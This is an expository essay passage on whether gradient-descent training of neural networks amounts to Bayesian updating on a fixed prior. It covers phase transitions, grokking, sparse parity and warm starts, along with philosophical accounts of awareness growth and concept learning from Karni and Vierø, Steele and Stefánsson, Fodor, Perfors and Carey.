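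Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. Their free energies are equal when 0.05n = 45 ln n, at about n = 8,100. With 1,000 examples, the posterior favours the simple solution by a factor of about 10¹¹³. With 8,000 examples the factor is only 83, and with 8,200 the posterior favours the complex solution by a factor of 87. Almost all the probability moves from the simple solution to the complex one while the training set grows by 2.5%.

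This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, since both solutions had positive prior probability from the start. Near the crossing, each new example multiplies the odds by about 1.045. That has no visible effect when the odds are 10¹¹³ to one, but it moves the probabilities by about one percentage point when the odds are even. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives a related prediction from the theory, that a training example's influence peaks at such transitions, and tests it on networks trained in the usual way.

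### Jumps in the posterior and jumps in training

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of jump in a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions these arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because it fixes three more weights.

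The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the theory, which strictly holds only as the number of examples becomes very large.

SGD also lingered at polygons, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. But Chen and colleagues never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even when they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. They point out that a jump in the posterior need not occur in training if the two regions are far apart or if a high barrier separates them. They conjecture only the converse, that every jump in training corresponds to one in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they observed and is inconclusive for two.

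Similar transitions occur in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 examples. Every example in a sequence follows y = t · x plus noise, where t is a hidden list of eight numbers drawn from a fixed collection of between 1 and 32,768 such lists. A network can estimate t by ridge regression, which works for any t, or it can memorize the collection and find the member that fits best. Memorizing always gives a lower loss on the training tasks.

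For collections of intermediate size, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later specialized in the memorized lists, which made them worse on new ones. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off as in the free energy. Training favors a simple solution at first and later replaces it with a more complex one that has a lower loss. Their estimates of λ supported this explanation.

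This explanation makes the extra assumption that training time acts like sample size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to SGD is only conjectured. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) more modestly treats the neighbourhood of a trained network's weights as a local Bayesian model. That can describe the region training reached, but it doesn't explain why training went there.

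### Grokking

In 2022 Power and co-workers reported that small transformers learning modular arithmetic could fit their training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for a long time and then suddenly generalize. Researchers call this grokking. In addition modulo 67, the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 67, like the hours on a clock. There are 67² = 4,489 pairs of numbers to add. If the network trains on half of them, about 10⁴¹⁰⁰ functions fit the training set perfectly, but only one is also correct on all the other pairs.

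The training set stays the same throughout, so the posterior does too, and the late improvement can't be an update on new evidence. If the posterior favours the correct rule, it did so from the start, and grokking is gradient descent taking a long time to find that rule.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that the free energy determines which solution the posterior prefers for a given training set, while the optimizer determines when training gets there. They derived λ for a two-layer network that squares the input to each hidden neuron. For typical solutions at modulus 67, each neuron that does distinct work adds 100 to λ, so a solution that needs fewer such neurons has a lower λ. On their account, grokking is a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a similar training loss and a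 lower λ. Their estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalization.

We would expect the reverse if training steps acted like additional examples. As the training set grows, the posterior moves towards solutions with lower loss and higher λ. Chen and colleagues match a jump in training with one in the posterior only if λ rises. By that condition, grokking as Cullen and colleagues describe it has no counterpart in the posterior.

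Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured how much of weight space belongs to memorizing and generalizing networks. They are the group that found high-volume networks beating SGD on other tasks, and they again used a Wang-Landau random walk, this time on a one-layer transformer with modulus 67 and half the pairs for training. They compared three rules:

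- For x + y, which the transformer learned easily, the typical network at low training loss generalized better than the trained network did for much of training.
- For x² + y, which took longer to learn, the advantage of the typical network was even larger.
- For x³ + xy² + y, which training never learned, the typical network didn't generalize either.

The third rule has a short formula, but the prior apparently gives it little weight, so a better search wouldn't have helped. For the first two rules, the search was slow. Volume never decreased along the path from memorizing to generalizing networks, so there was no barrier to cross.

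The team compares grokking to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools too fast for its molecules to form a crystal gets stuck in a disordered state, then slowly relaxes towards a more stable one. Training likewise reduces the loss so fast that the weights get stuck in a memorizing region. Once the loss is low, the gradients are small, so the weights move slowly. When the team prevented severe memorization by fixing the length of the weight vector at 30, grokking almost disappeared and the trained network stayed close to the typical one.

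Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that adds noise and pushes the network away from losses it has already visited often. On modular addition, WanD and AdamW, a standard optimizer, both generalized after about 2,000 steps, but WanD had almost no gap between fitting the training data and generalizing. It must therefore have closed the gap mainly by fitting the training data later. On x² + y, a blend of WanD and AdamW generalized in roughly a third of the time, but the schedule for blending them used the test accuracy, which a real learner wouldn't have. They also report that WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable close to generalization.

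With WanD, the length of the weight vector grew to about 175 while the network generalized. This counts against the theory that grokking happens only when the weights shrink into a favourable range. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise finds that the delay can persist without weight decay, although regularization can change how long the delay lasts or prevent the network from reaching a given test accuracy.

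Researchers still dispute whether grokking is a phase transition. Rubin and co-workers found two states separated by a barrier, but in different networks and on different data. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that a late, sharp improvement doesn't by itself establish what kind of transition is taking place. The answer matters little for the Bayesian question, because the posterior is constant with or without a barrier.

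Grokking matters for the claim P_SGD ≈ P_B. P_SGD is defined by stopping training at the first perfect fit, and on these tasks the network at that point has memorized the training data without generalizing. If most of the posterior belongs to networks that generalize, the claim fails badly here. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that most of it does, but don't prove it, because their typical networks have a low training loss, whereas P_B also includes the many networks that only just fit the data.

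### Sparse parity: what the data imply and what training finds

In sparse parity, the learner must find the few input bits, each +1 or −1, whose product is the label. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are (50 × 49 × 48)/6 = 19,600 candidates. Any two candidates disagree on half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. Under a uniform prior over the candidates, 15 examples leave 0.6 wrong candidates on average, and 20 leave 0.02.

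Gradient training can't eliminate candidates like this. A guess with two correct bits and one wrong bit is right exactly half the time, the same as a guess with no correct bits, so accuracy doesn't show which guess is closer. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), methods that rely on noisy averages over the data need on the order of nᵏ such averages to find k relevant bits among n. For three relevant bits out of 50, nᵏ is 125,000.

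SGD nevertheless learned every small version of the task tested, with up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. It did so within 100,000 steps for 15 types of network, though sometimes only at one learning rate and in a fifth of the runs. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that SGD searches blindly until it succeeds by chance. In a blind search, the most likely time to succeed is the first attempt, yet none of a million training runs succeeded early. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples SGD drew.

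Their simplified network shows how steady progress can remain hidden. It splits the inputs into groups, adds up the weighted inputs in each group and multiplies the sums. Suppose there are three groups of 100 inputs, each group contains one relevant bit, and all weights start at 1. With unlimited data, gradient descent in very small steps leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged and increases each relevant weight w at a rate of w², because the signal for each is the product of the other two. At time t, each relevant weight is 1/(1 − t).

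The 99 irrelevant bits in each group add noise of about 10, so a relevant weight has little effect until it is about that large. At t = 0.5 the weight has doubled, but the error is still 49.8%. At t = 0.9 the weight has reached 10 and the error is about 34%, and by t = 0.99 the error is zero. The weights follow the same simple rule throughout, and no new evidence arrives when the error drops.

The gap between 20 examples and 125,000 averages doesn't directly test P_SGD ≈ P_B, because a network's prior isn't uniform over parities. Barak and colleagues note that the probability of a random network coming close to a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. Suppose this probability is 2^(−cn) for some constant c, and that the other functions fit the labels no better than coin flips. Each example then halves the combined weight of the other functions, so the parity outweighs them after about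 cn examples. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to n, whereas under a uniform prior over parities it grows only with the logarithm of n.

When four of 35 bits are relevant, we can roughly separate the effect of the prior from that of the search. Under a uniform prior over the 52,360 possible sets of four bits, 16 examples rule out all but the correct set and, on average, less than one wrong one. In the Langevin runs of Göring and colleagues, which approximate the network's posterior, the relevant bits emerged somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples. In the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, finding the bits from the first gradient takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or about 43,000 here.

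SGD can learn the parity from fewer examples than the last figure. Barak and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay on much smaller fixed sets, passing over the same examples repeatedly, and these networks learned the parity after a period of grokking. So extra training time can partly make up for a lack of examples, even though it does not affect the posterior.

### The order of the data

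Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor per example, and the product doesn't depend on the order of the examples. If training samples from the posterior regardless of the starting weights, a network trained on half the images and then on all of them should be as accurate as one trained on all of them from new random weights.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm-started networks are usually less accurate on new images than networks trained from scratch. They trained each warm-started model on half of the training images until it converged, then continued on all of them. The old images stayed in the training set, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The table gives accuracy on new images.

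| Model and data | Optimizer | New random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, photographed house numbers | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR10 | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR10 | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both kinds of ResNet fitted the training data equally well. On CIFAR10, a few passes through the first half of the images were enough to cause some of the damage. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the training set grew. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but networks trained with those settings had largely lost the weights from the first round and took about as long to train as new ones.

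A warm start hardly hurt logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. We might expect this from the linear case. If a linear model can fit the examples, only one combination of the training inputs can be added to its initial weights to give a perfect fit, so training on half the data first leads to exactly the same weights. Gradient descent in linear regression therefore still samples from the posterior after a warm start. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because their features also change in the first round of training.

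Ash and Adams's simple remedy was to multiply all the weights by a number below 1 and add a little noise before the second round of training. Shrinking the weights doesn't change the labels predicted by a ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, yet stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy after further training. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore learn differently from the same new data, whereas a Bayesian update depends only on the probabilities of the functions.

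The claim that P_SGD ≈ P_B is only about training from random initial weights, so results from warm starts don't contradict it. But this restricts the claim to a single round of training. If the data arrive in stages, we can't treat each round of SGD as another Bayesian update, even if the first round was close to one.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects this problem with grokking, which it describes as a shift from "lazy" learning, in which a network mostly reuses its existing features, to a much slower "rich" phase that reorganizes them. A warm-started network may fit the new examples without entering the rich phase, which would explain why it can fit all the data and still generalize worse.

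### New features under a fixed prior

Training can produce neurons that respond to a pattern no neuron singled out at the start. Bayes' rule can produce such neurons from a fixed prior. Suppose a hidden neuron copies one of 35 inputs, each equally probable beforehand. If the data show that the label follows the third input, the posterior probability that the neuron copies that input is 1. The neuron now has a feature suited to the task, but the 35 possibilities and their prior probabilities are unchanged.

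The mean-field model of Göring and colleagues works out a more realistic case. A mean-field model replaces the many influences of the other neurons on each neuron with their average. Three terms then determine the posterior distribution of a neuron's weights:

- The Gaussian prior keeps the weights small and treats all inputs alike.
- A second term penalizes strong responses.
- The third rewards the neuron for matching the part of the label that the others don't yet predict.

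With few examples, the first two terms dominate and the neurons weight the relevant inputs no more heavily than the others. Above a critical number of examples, the third term outweighs the first two and the distribution stretches towards the relevant inputs. In networks trained on a target that depended on four of 35 input bits, only nine of the 512 hidden neurons became strongly aligned with it. The Gaussian prior over weights and the prior over functions were the same before and after this transition.

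The model also shows why features stop adapting in the infinite-width limit. As the number of neurons N grows, the reward for any one neuron shrinks as 1/√N, while its prior stays just as strong. The features therefore freeze because of the infinite width rather than the fixed prior.

The extended model that matched the measured errors gives each input its own prior variance and fits these variances to the data. The networks themselves kept one fixed Gaussian prior throughout training. The adjustable variances approximate the effects of interactions between neurons that the averaging removes.

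## Accounts of learning something unforeseen

Bayes' rule can account for a discovery only if the discovered possibility had some probability beforehand. But people also discover possibilities they had never thought of. Philosophers and economists disagree about how beliefs should change when this happens, and psychologists have a related dispute about whether anyone can learn a new concept at all.

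### What conditioning cannot do

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) uses the example of an evening at the local cinema. You don't know which film is showing, but you have thought of two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy. Suppose you give probability 0.4 to a German thriller, 0.2 to a German comedy, 0.3 to a French thriller and 0.1 to a French comedy.

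If you learn that the film is German, Bayes' rule raises the German thriller to 2/3 and the German comedy to 1/3.

This procedure can never raise a probability from zero. The new probability of a proposition B after learning A is P(A and B)/P(A). "A and B" can't be more probable than B, so if P(B) is zero, the new probability is zero too. Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule to uncertain evidence has the same limit, because it takes a weighted average of such conditional probabilities, all of which are zero when P(B) is zero.

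A proposition that you have never considered has no probability, not even zero. Conditioning redistributes probability over an existing list of propositions and cannot add to it. In the example, "thriller or comedy" has probability 1 and keeps it whatever you learn, so no probability is left for a drama.

Philosophers call a change in the list itself awareness growth, and they distinguish two kinds:

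- Refinement splits old possibilities. You realize that the language of a film can be easy or difficult, so your four possibilities become eight.
- Expansion adds new ones. You realize that the film could be a drama, so your four possibilities become six.

Before a refinement, the old list is too coarse but covers every case. An expansion shows that it didn't.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for both kinds: when awareness grows, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If you give dramas a total probability of 0.2, the rule multiplies each old probability by 0.8.

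| Film | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German thriller | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| German comedy | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| French thriller | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| French comedy | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Drama | not considered | 0.20 |

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If you later learn that the film isn't a drama, ordinary conditioning restores the first column.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose you think a film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and you value money in proportion to its amount. You are then indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the film is in German and one that pays $200 if it is in French. Now you become aware of a third language, and both bets pay the same if the film is in that language. Karni and Vierø assume that your preference should not change, because the bets still differ only in what they pay for German and French.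 You are still indifferent, so German must still be twice as probable as French.

In their model, a possibility specifies the result of each available action. With two actions and two results, there are 2² = 4 possibilities. Adding a third result gives 3² = 9, which is an expansion. Adding a third action instead gives 2³ = 8, which is a refinement, since each old possibility splits in two. The old possibilities still cover every case after a refinement, so keeping the ratios between their probabilities also keeps the probabilities themselves.

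Karni and Vierø treat separately the case where someone can conceive of a possibility but gives it probability zero. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, hospital doctors stood the legs of beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the yellow fever, but not about the connection between them. In the model, discovering such a link gives positive probability to a possibility that was already conceivable. Conditioning can't raise a probability from zero either, and Karni and Vierø again keep the ratios between the probabilities that were already positive.

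The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, so the value in the table was an assumption. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior either. The comparison is fair, but it means that their rule gives only part of an answer.

### When the old ratios should change

The rule looks wrong when the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. Suppose you think of two explanations, an affair and an ordinary visit between friends, and give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Someone then points out that the two may be planning your surprise party, and you give this a probability of 0.5, halving the other two. If they are planning a party, they are just friends, so the probability that they are just friends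 rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the probability of an affair falls to 0.4. The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3 without any irrationality on your part.

Refinement can have the same effect. When you realize that films differ in how difficult their language is, you may think that the simple-minded owner of the cinema would choose one with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If you give easy language a probability of 0.9, and a thriller a probability of 0.8 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

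Steele and Stefánsson consider several ways to defend the rule. A defender could say that "they are friends" becomes a different proposition once you're aware of parties, so the rule never applied to it. But then the rule would hardly ever apply to anything. A defender could also say that the film example only corrects sloppy reasoning, since you knew about the owner all along. They answer that the inference depended on the idea of language difficulty, which you didn't have. The most natural defence splits the change into two steps, first awareness growth that keeps the ratios and then ordinary learning. They object that nothing prompts the second step, because you receive no further evidence.

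A weaker rule fixes only the probabilities conditional on the old possibilities. It handles the surprise party, because if we set the party aside, an affair still has probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But it fails for refinement, where the old possibilities still cover every case, so the rule forbids any change, including the one from 0.7 to 0.75. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth can change any part of a person's old beliefs.

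Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that is harder to answer. In the first, you are staying with Bob, whose landlord lives in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give probability 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to lower both probabilities equally, say to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2.

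In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You assign a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realize that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall, for instance to 0.4.

The two cases start with the same numbers and logical relations, yet they call for different changes. If we apply the rule to every pair of old propositions, it also rules out the discovery. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable, so they must remain so, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested keeping the ratio only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. That version works for the tenants but fails for the coin, because it keeps heads and lion equally probable.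 If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and lion get 0.45 each, so the probability that a fair coin lands tails becomes 0.55.

Mahtani concludes that something about the person other than their old probabilities must settle the new ones. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend of the household would be astonished. Mahtani takes this difference as a sign that both already had some attitude towards the possibility, although neither had consciously thought of it. If that attitude counts as a probability, some apparent cases of awareness growth are ordinary conditioning. Mahtani doesn't extend this to radically new concepts.

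A simpler explanation for part of the difference between the two cases may be that the 0.5 for heads came from knowing that the coin is fair, whereas the 0.5 for the landlord came from counting suspects. A list of probabilities doesn't include these reasons. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by separating how a person becomes aware of new possibilities from how they extend their beliefs to them, and argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs.

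### "Something else"

A cautious person might include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", from the start. A new theory would then take its probability from the catch-all, so every expansion would become a refinement and no probability would have to rise from zero.

The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor gives 45% to each of two diseases and 10% to "something else". A test result has probability 0.2 under the first disease and 0.1 under the second. Bayes' rule also requires its probability under "something else", which is an average over all the diseases the doctor hasn't thought of:

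P(E | something else) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ | something else)

The doctor can't list the hypotheses Hᵢ, so neither factor has a definite value. If the average is 0, the first disease has a probability of 67%. If it is 1, that probability falls to 38% and the probability of "something else" rises to 43%. The first disease is twice as probable as the second in either case, so the doctor can still compare the two known diseases, but can't work out whether to believe either diagnosis.

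Steele and Stefánsson's more basic worry is that "something else" means everything outside the known hypotheses, which is well defined only relative to a complete set of possibilities, and the doctor doesn't have one. They grant that people can hold vague propositions of this form but see no reason why rationality should require them to. An outside observer who knows all the diseases could define the catch-all precisely, but the definition would describe the observer's possibilities, not the doctor's.

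Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who have beliefs about how likely such a discovery is. Those beliefs supply a prior for the unknown, but the doctor still wouldn't know how well an unknown disease would predict the test result.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

So far, the discoveries have mostly combined familiar ideas. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked where the ideas themselves come from and argued from 1975 onwards that people can't get them by testing hypotheses.

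*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) sets out the argument as a circle. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, you must consider a hypothesis that involves it, which requires being able to think thoughts that involve the concept. But anyone who can do that already has the concept, so there is nothing left to learn.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see objects of different shapes, colours and sizes and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. A Bayesian model of this gives a prior probability to every combination of some basic concepts and revises these probabilities as examples come in. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains that such a model changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but never the support, the set of hypotheses it considers. On Fodor's view, participants find out that "dax" means "small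 or red", but they don't acquire the concept "small or red" in this way.

It follows that learning can't increase what a mind can express. If a new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it. If it isn't, the learner can't state the hypothesis that needs testing. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, in which no program can extend what the language can express.

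In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any everyday concepts break down into simpler ones, so nearly all, including "carburettor", must be innate. He meant that a person's biology fixes which concepts are available, though some appear only when the right experience triggers them. In 2008 he argued that even concepts that combine simpler ones can't be learned, because anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular". He allowed that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as through a brute process in the brain, but he didn't count those as learning.

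### Latent and explicit hypotheses

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, accepts that every learner starts with a fixed space of hypotheses, but distinguishes this latent hypothesis space from an explicit one. The latent space contains every hypothesis the learner could ever represent, while the explicit space contains only those it currently represents and can compare, test and use.

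Perfors illustrates this with an English typewriter and an endless supply of paper. The typewriter can produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The latent space contains every document it could produce, but people can read, edit or burn only the documents that someone has typed. Learning includes both typing new documents and choosing among them, and it never adds anything to the latent space.

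Perfors argues that no process could add hypotheses to the latent space, except at random. If a non-random process did, we could describe its rules, and those rules would determine in advance everything it could ever add. The added hypotheses would therefore have been latent all along in a larger space. Similarly, a typist who can swap the keyboard for a Cyrillic one can produce documents that look entirely new, but the available keyboards determine which documents are possible.

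Fodor's point is therefore "true but trivial" if having a concept means being able, in principle, to represent it. If it means being able to reason with the concept, then learning a concept doesn't require already having it, because testing a hypothesis doesn't make it explicit. The learner builds the hypothesis from parts, much as a typist builds text from keystrokes, and the parts need not be concepts that the learner can think about or put into words. This would also explain why everyday concepts are hard to define in terms of other concepts.

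Fodor came close to this position in 1981. Rule and Piantadosi report that he then allowed for complex concepts that are available only as hypotheses, and that the rest of the mind can't use until the evidence confirms them. He dropped the idea in 2008. Perfors and the earlier Fodor disagree more about how much of the process counts as learning than about how it works.

Deigan disputes a different step in the circularity argument, pointing out that doing something once doesn't prove you have the ability to do it. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may happen to get number 58, but can't draw number 58 at will. Many models of human learning generate hypotheses by random sampling, so a learner could hit on a hypothesis by luck, find that it fits, and only then gain the ability to think of it reliably. Rule and Piantadosi note that this reply works only if chance plays a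 real part in the search.

### How a learner might build a new concept

In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), the psychologist Susan Carey argues that learning sometimes requires means of representation more powerful than those the learner started with. The concept of number, for example, first covered only the positive integers and later included zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as π.

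Carey calls the mechanism Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Children first learn the counting words as a list of placeholders, whose only meaning at first is their order. They then connect the first few words with small sets of objects, and notice that each next word goes with one more object. By extending this pattern to the whole list, they can represent numbers far larger than any set they could represent before. Placeholders can also work in later learning. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives the example of statistics students who could learn how "alpha" and "critical value" are related before they know what either term means.

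The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children must have been able to express the number concepts all along, and that bootstrapping only makes them usable. Carey replied in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) that early and later conceptual systems are radically discontinuous, although children start with rich concepts. In Perfors's terms, Rey's objection concerns the latent space, while Carey's evidence concerns the explicit one. Rule and Piantadosi point out that whether bootstrapping yields anything new depends on which analogies a child could draw, and that Carey doesn't specify these.

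Their own solution starts from limited memory. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time can't form a concept that takes six, even if it has all the parts. But if it first builds two groups of three symbols and gives each group a name, the same concept takes only two. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* likewise explains how people with limited capacities reach complex concepts by reusing those they have already worked out.

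Rule and Piantadosi also argue that human minds can probably express any computation, given enough time and memory. If so, every concept is in every person's latent space, and we learn nothing about a person from the fact that a particular concept is in theirs. The interesting differences between people are in which concepts they can reach with the time, memory and concepts they already have.

### Two tests for a discovery

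These debates suggest two tests for any apparent discovery, which can give different answers. One is whether the possibility was in the prior's support, meaning it had positive probability. The other is whether the learner could represent the possibility and weigh it against the alternatives before the evidence arrived.

| | Learner could represent and weigh it | Learner could not |
|---|---|---|
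| In the support | Ordinary update, such as learning that the film is German | Conditioning for an observer who knows the full space, awareness growth for the learner |
| Outside the support | No evidence can raise it, so the learner needs a new prior | The learner needs both a new prior and a new way to represent it |

The lower left cell can be filled because anyone can state a possibility and still give it probability zero. XOR is such a possibility for the single threshold unit. The upper right cell requires that we can assign probabilities to possibilities the learner has never entertained. Mahtani does this by asking how a person would bet or how surprised they would be, and a modeller can do it by writing down the learner's latent space.

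Being able to represent a possibility is also different from being able to weigh it. The doctor can represent "something else" but can't weigh it, because it makes no definite prediction about the test. A learner who finds a hypothesis by luck can weigh it briefly but may then be unable to find it again.

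## Whether a fixed function space makes every discovery an update

The architecture of a network determines which functions it can compute, so in one sense training only ever finds what was already there. Together with the claim about SGD, this suggests that nothing a network learns calls for more than Bayes' rule. The argument has three premises:

- The architecture fixes the set of functions the network can compute.
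- Random initialization gives every function that training later finds a positive prior probability.
- Training ends at each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to its prior probability.

If all three hold, every discovery comes from conditioning a fixed prior on the training data.

### What each premise contributes

A learner can stay within a fixed set of functions without following Bayes' rule. The threshold unit with two inputs can compute 14 functions, and four of them still fit after the examples +1 at (1, 1) and +1 at (1, −1). A learner that always chose "x₁ or x₂" at this point would stay within the set, but it would not be following Bayes' rule, which gives that function a probability of only 3/14.

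If a discovery has positive prior probability, conditioning could have led to it. But if the unit's inputs can be any real numbers, the boundary between its two labels is a straight line, and random weights produce any exact line with probability zero. The claim of positive probability therefore has to be about labels on a finite list of inputs, or about whole groups of similar functions. Even a positive probability can be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated one part in 10^(3.6×10⁸) for the region around a small language model.

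The disputed premise, that the optimizer chooses functions in proportion to their prior probability, is also the only one that makes learning Bayesian. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose explain that the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space, so the optimizer only has to sample without bias from the weights with low loss. Some optimizers may not do this. They suggest thinking of Adam and similar methods as approximations of natural gradient descent, which in effect takes its steps in function space instead of weight space. That would partly cancel the advantage of functions that many weight settings produce, and it might explain why these methods often generalize worse than SGD. If so, two optimizers could train the same network from the same prior and differ in how closely they follow it.

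| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Training never finds a function outside the original set | Fixed set |
| Conditioning could have produced the discovery | Fixed set and positive prior |
| Over many runs, discoveries occur as often as conditioning implies | All three |
| The learner had considered the possibility beforehand | All three are not enough |

The last row matters because awareness growth is a change in what a learner can consider, and none of the premises mentions that.

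### Every forecaster conditions on something

One objection is that the conclusion is trivial, because any systematic forecaster conditions on a fixed prior. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, consider someone who gives a probability for each of a series of yes-or-no events, such as rain on successive days. A forecasting strategy is a rule that gives the probability of the next event for every possible past. Multiplying the rule's forecasts together gives a joint distribution over whole sequences, and conditioning that distribution on the past recovers the forecasts.

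Suppose a gambler gives the first coin toss even odds and then always gives 90% to the side that didn't come up last. The joint probability of heads, heads, tails is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, and that of heads, heads is 0.05. Conditioning therefore gives tails a probability of 0.045/0.05 = 90% after two heads, which matches the gambler's rule. The gambler's predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly, under a strange prior that expects the sides to alternate.

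The same is true of a weather forecaster who predicts from the overall frequency of rain for 100 days and then starts looking for weekly cycles. If the forecaster's rule specifies the switch, the joint distribution already includes it, so what we would naturally call a new idea is an ordinary update. The only exception is a forecaster with no rule, a case Dawid and Vovk allow for. A real forecaster may just come up with a number each day, and many different joint distributions then agree with the recorded numbers.

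Sterkenburg thinks the idea that machine learning is gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal predictor is empty in the same way. For any method that a computer can run, we could choose a universal computer and resource limits that make the method count as an approximation of the ideal. He relates this to Max Albert's 2001 complaint that any conclusion can be presented after the fact as the result of a Bayesian inference.

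The reply is that the claim about networks specifies the prior in advance. We can estimate P(f) by drawing random weights before training, so the estimate can be wrong about what training will produce. This would be impossible if we reconstructed the prior from the results of training. The estimate is slightly wrong for the threshold unit, where gradient descent reaches the two OR types less often than Bayes' rule implies.

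Using SGD as a forecaster separates the trivial claim from the claim about the architecture's prior. Suppose we put some images in a fixed order and, before each one, train many new networks on the earlier images and their labels. The share of networks that classify the next image as "even" is the forecast probability of that label. By Dawid and Vovk's construction, these forecasts define a joint distribution over the labels whatever SGD does, so the trivial claim always holds. But if SGD samples the posterior, the probabilities forecast for the correct labels must multiply to P(S) for every order of the images. If the product were 0.03 in one order and 0.05 in another, no prior over functions could account for both, and the claim about the architecture's prior would fail.

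The objection works against the general claim that each discovery was an update on some prior. It does not refute the specific claim about gradient descent, but support for that claim then has to come from the experiments, not the general argument.

### Every finite machine has a fixed set of functions

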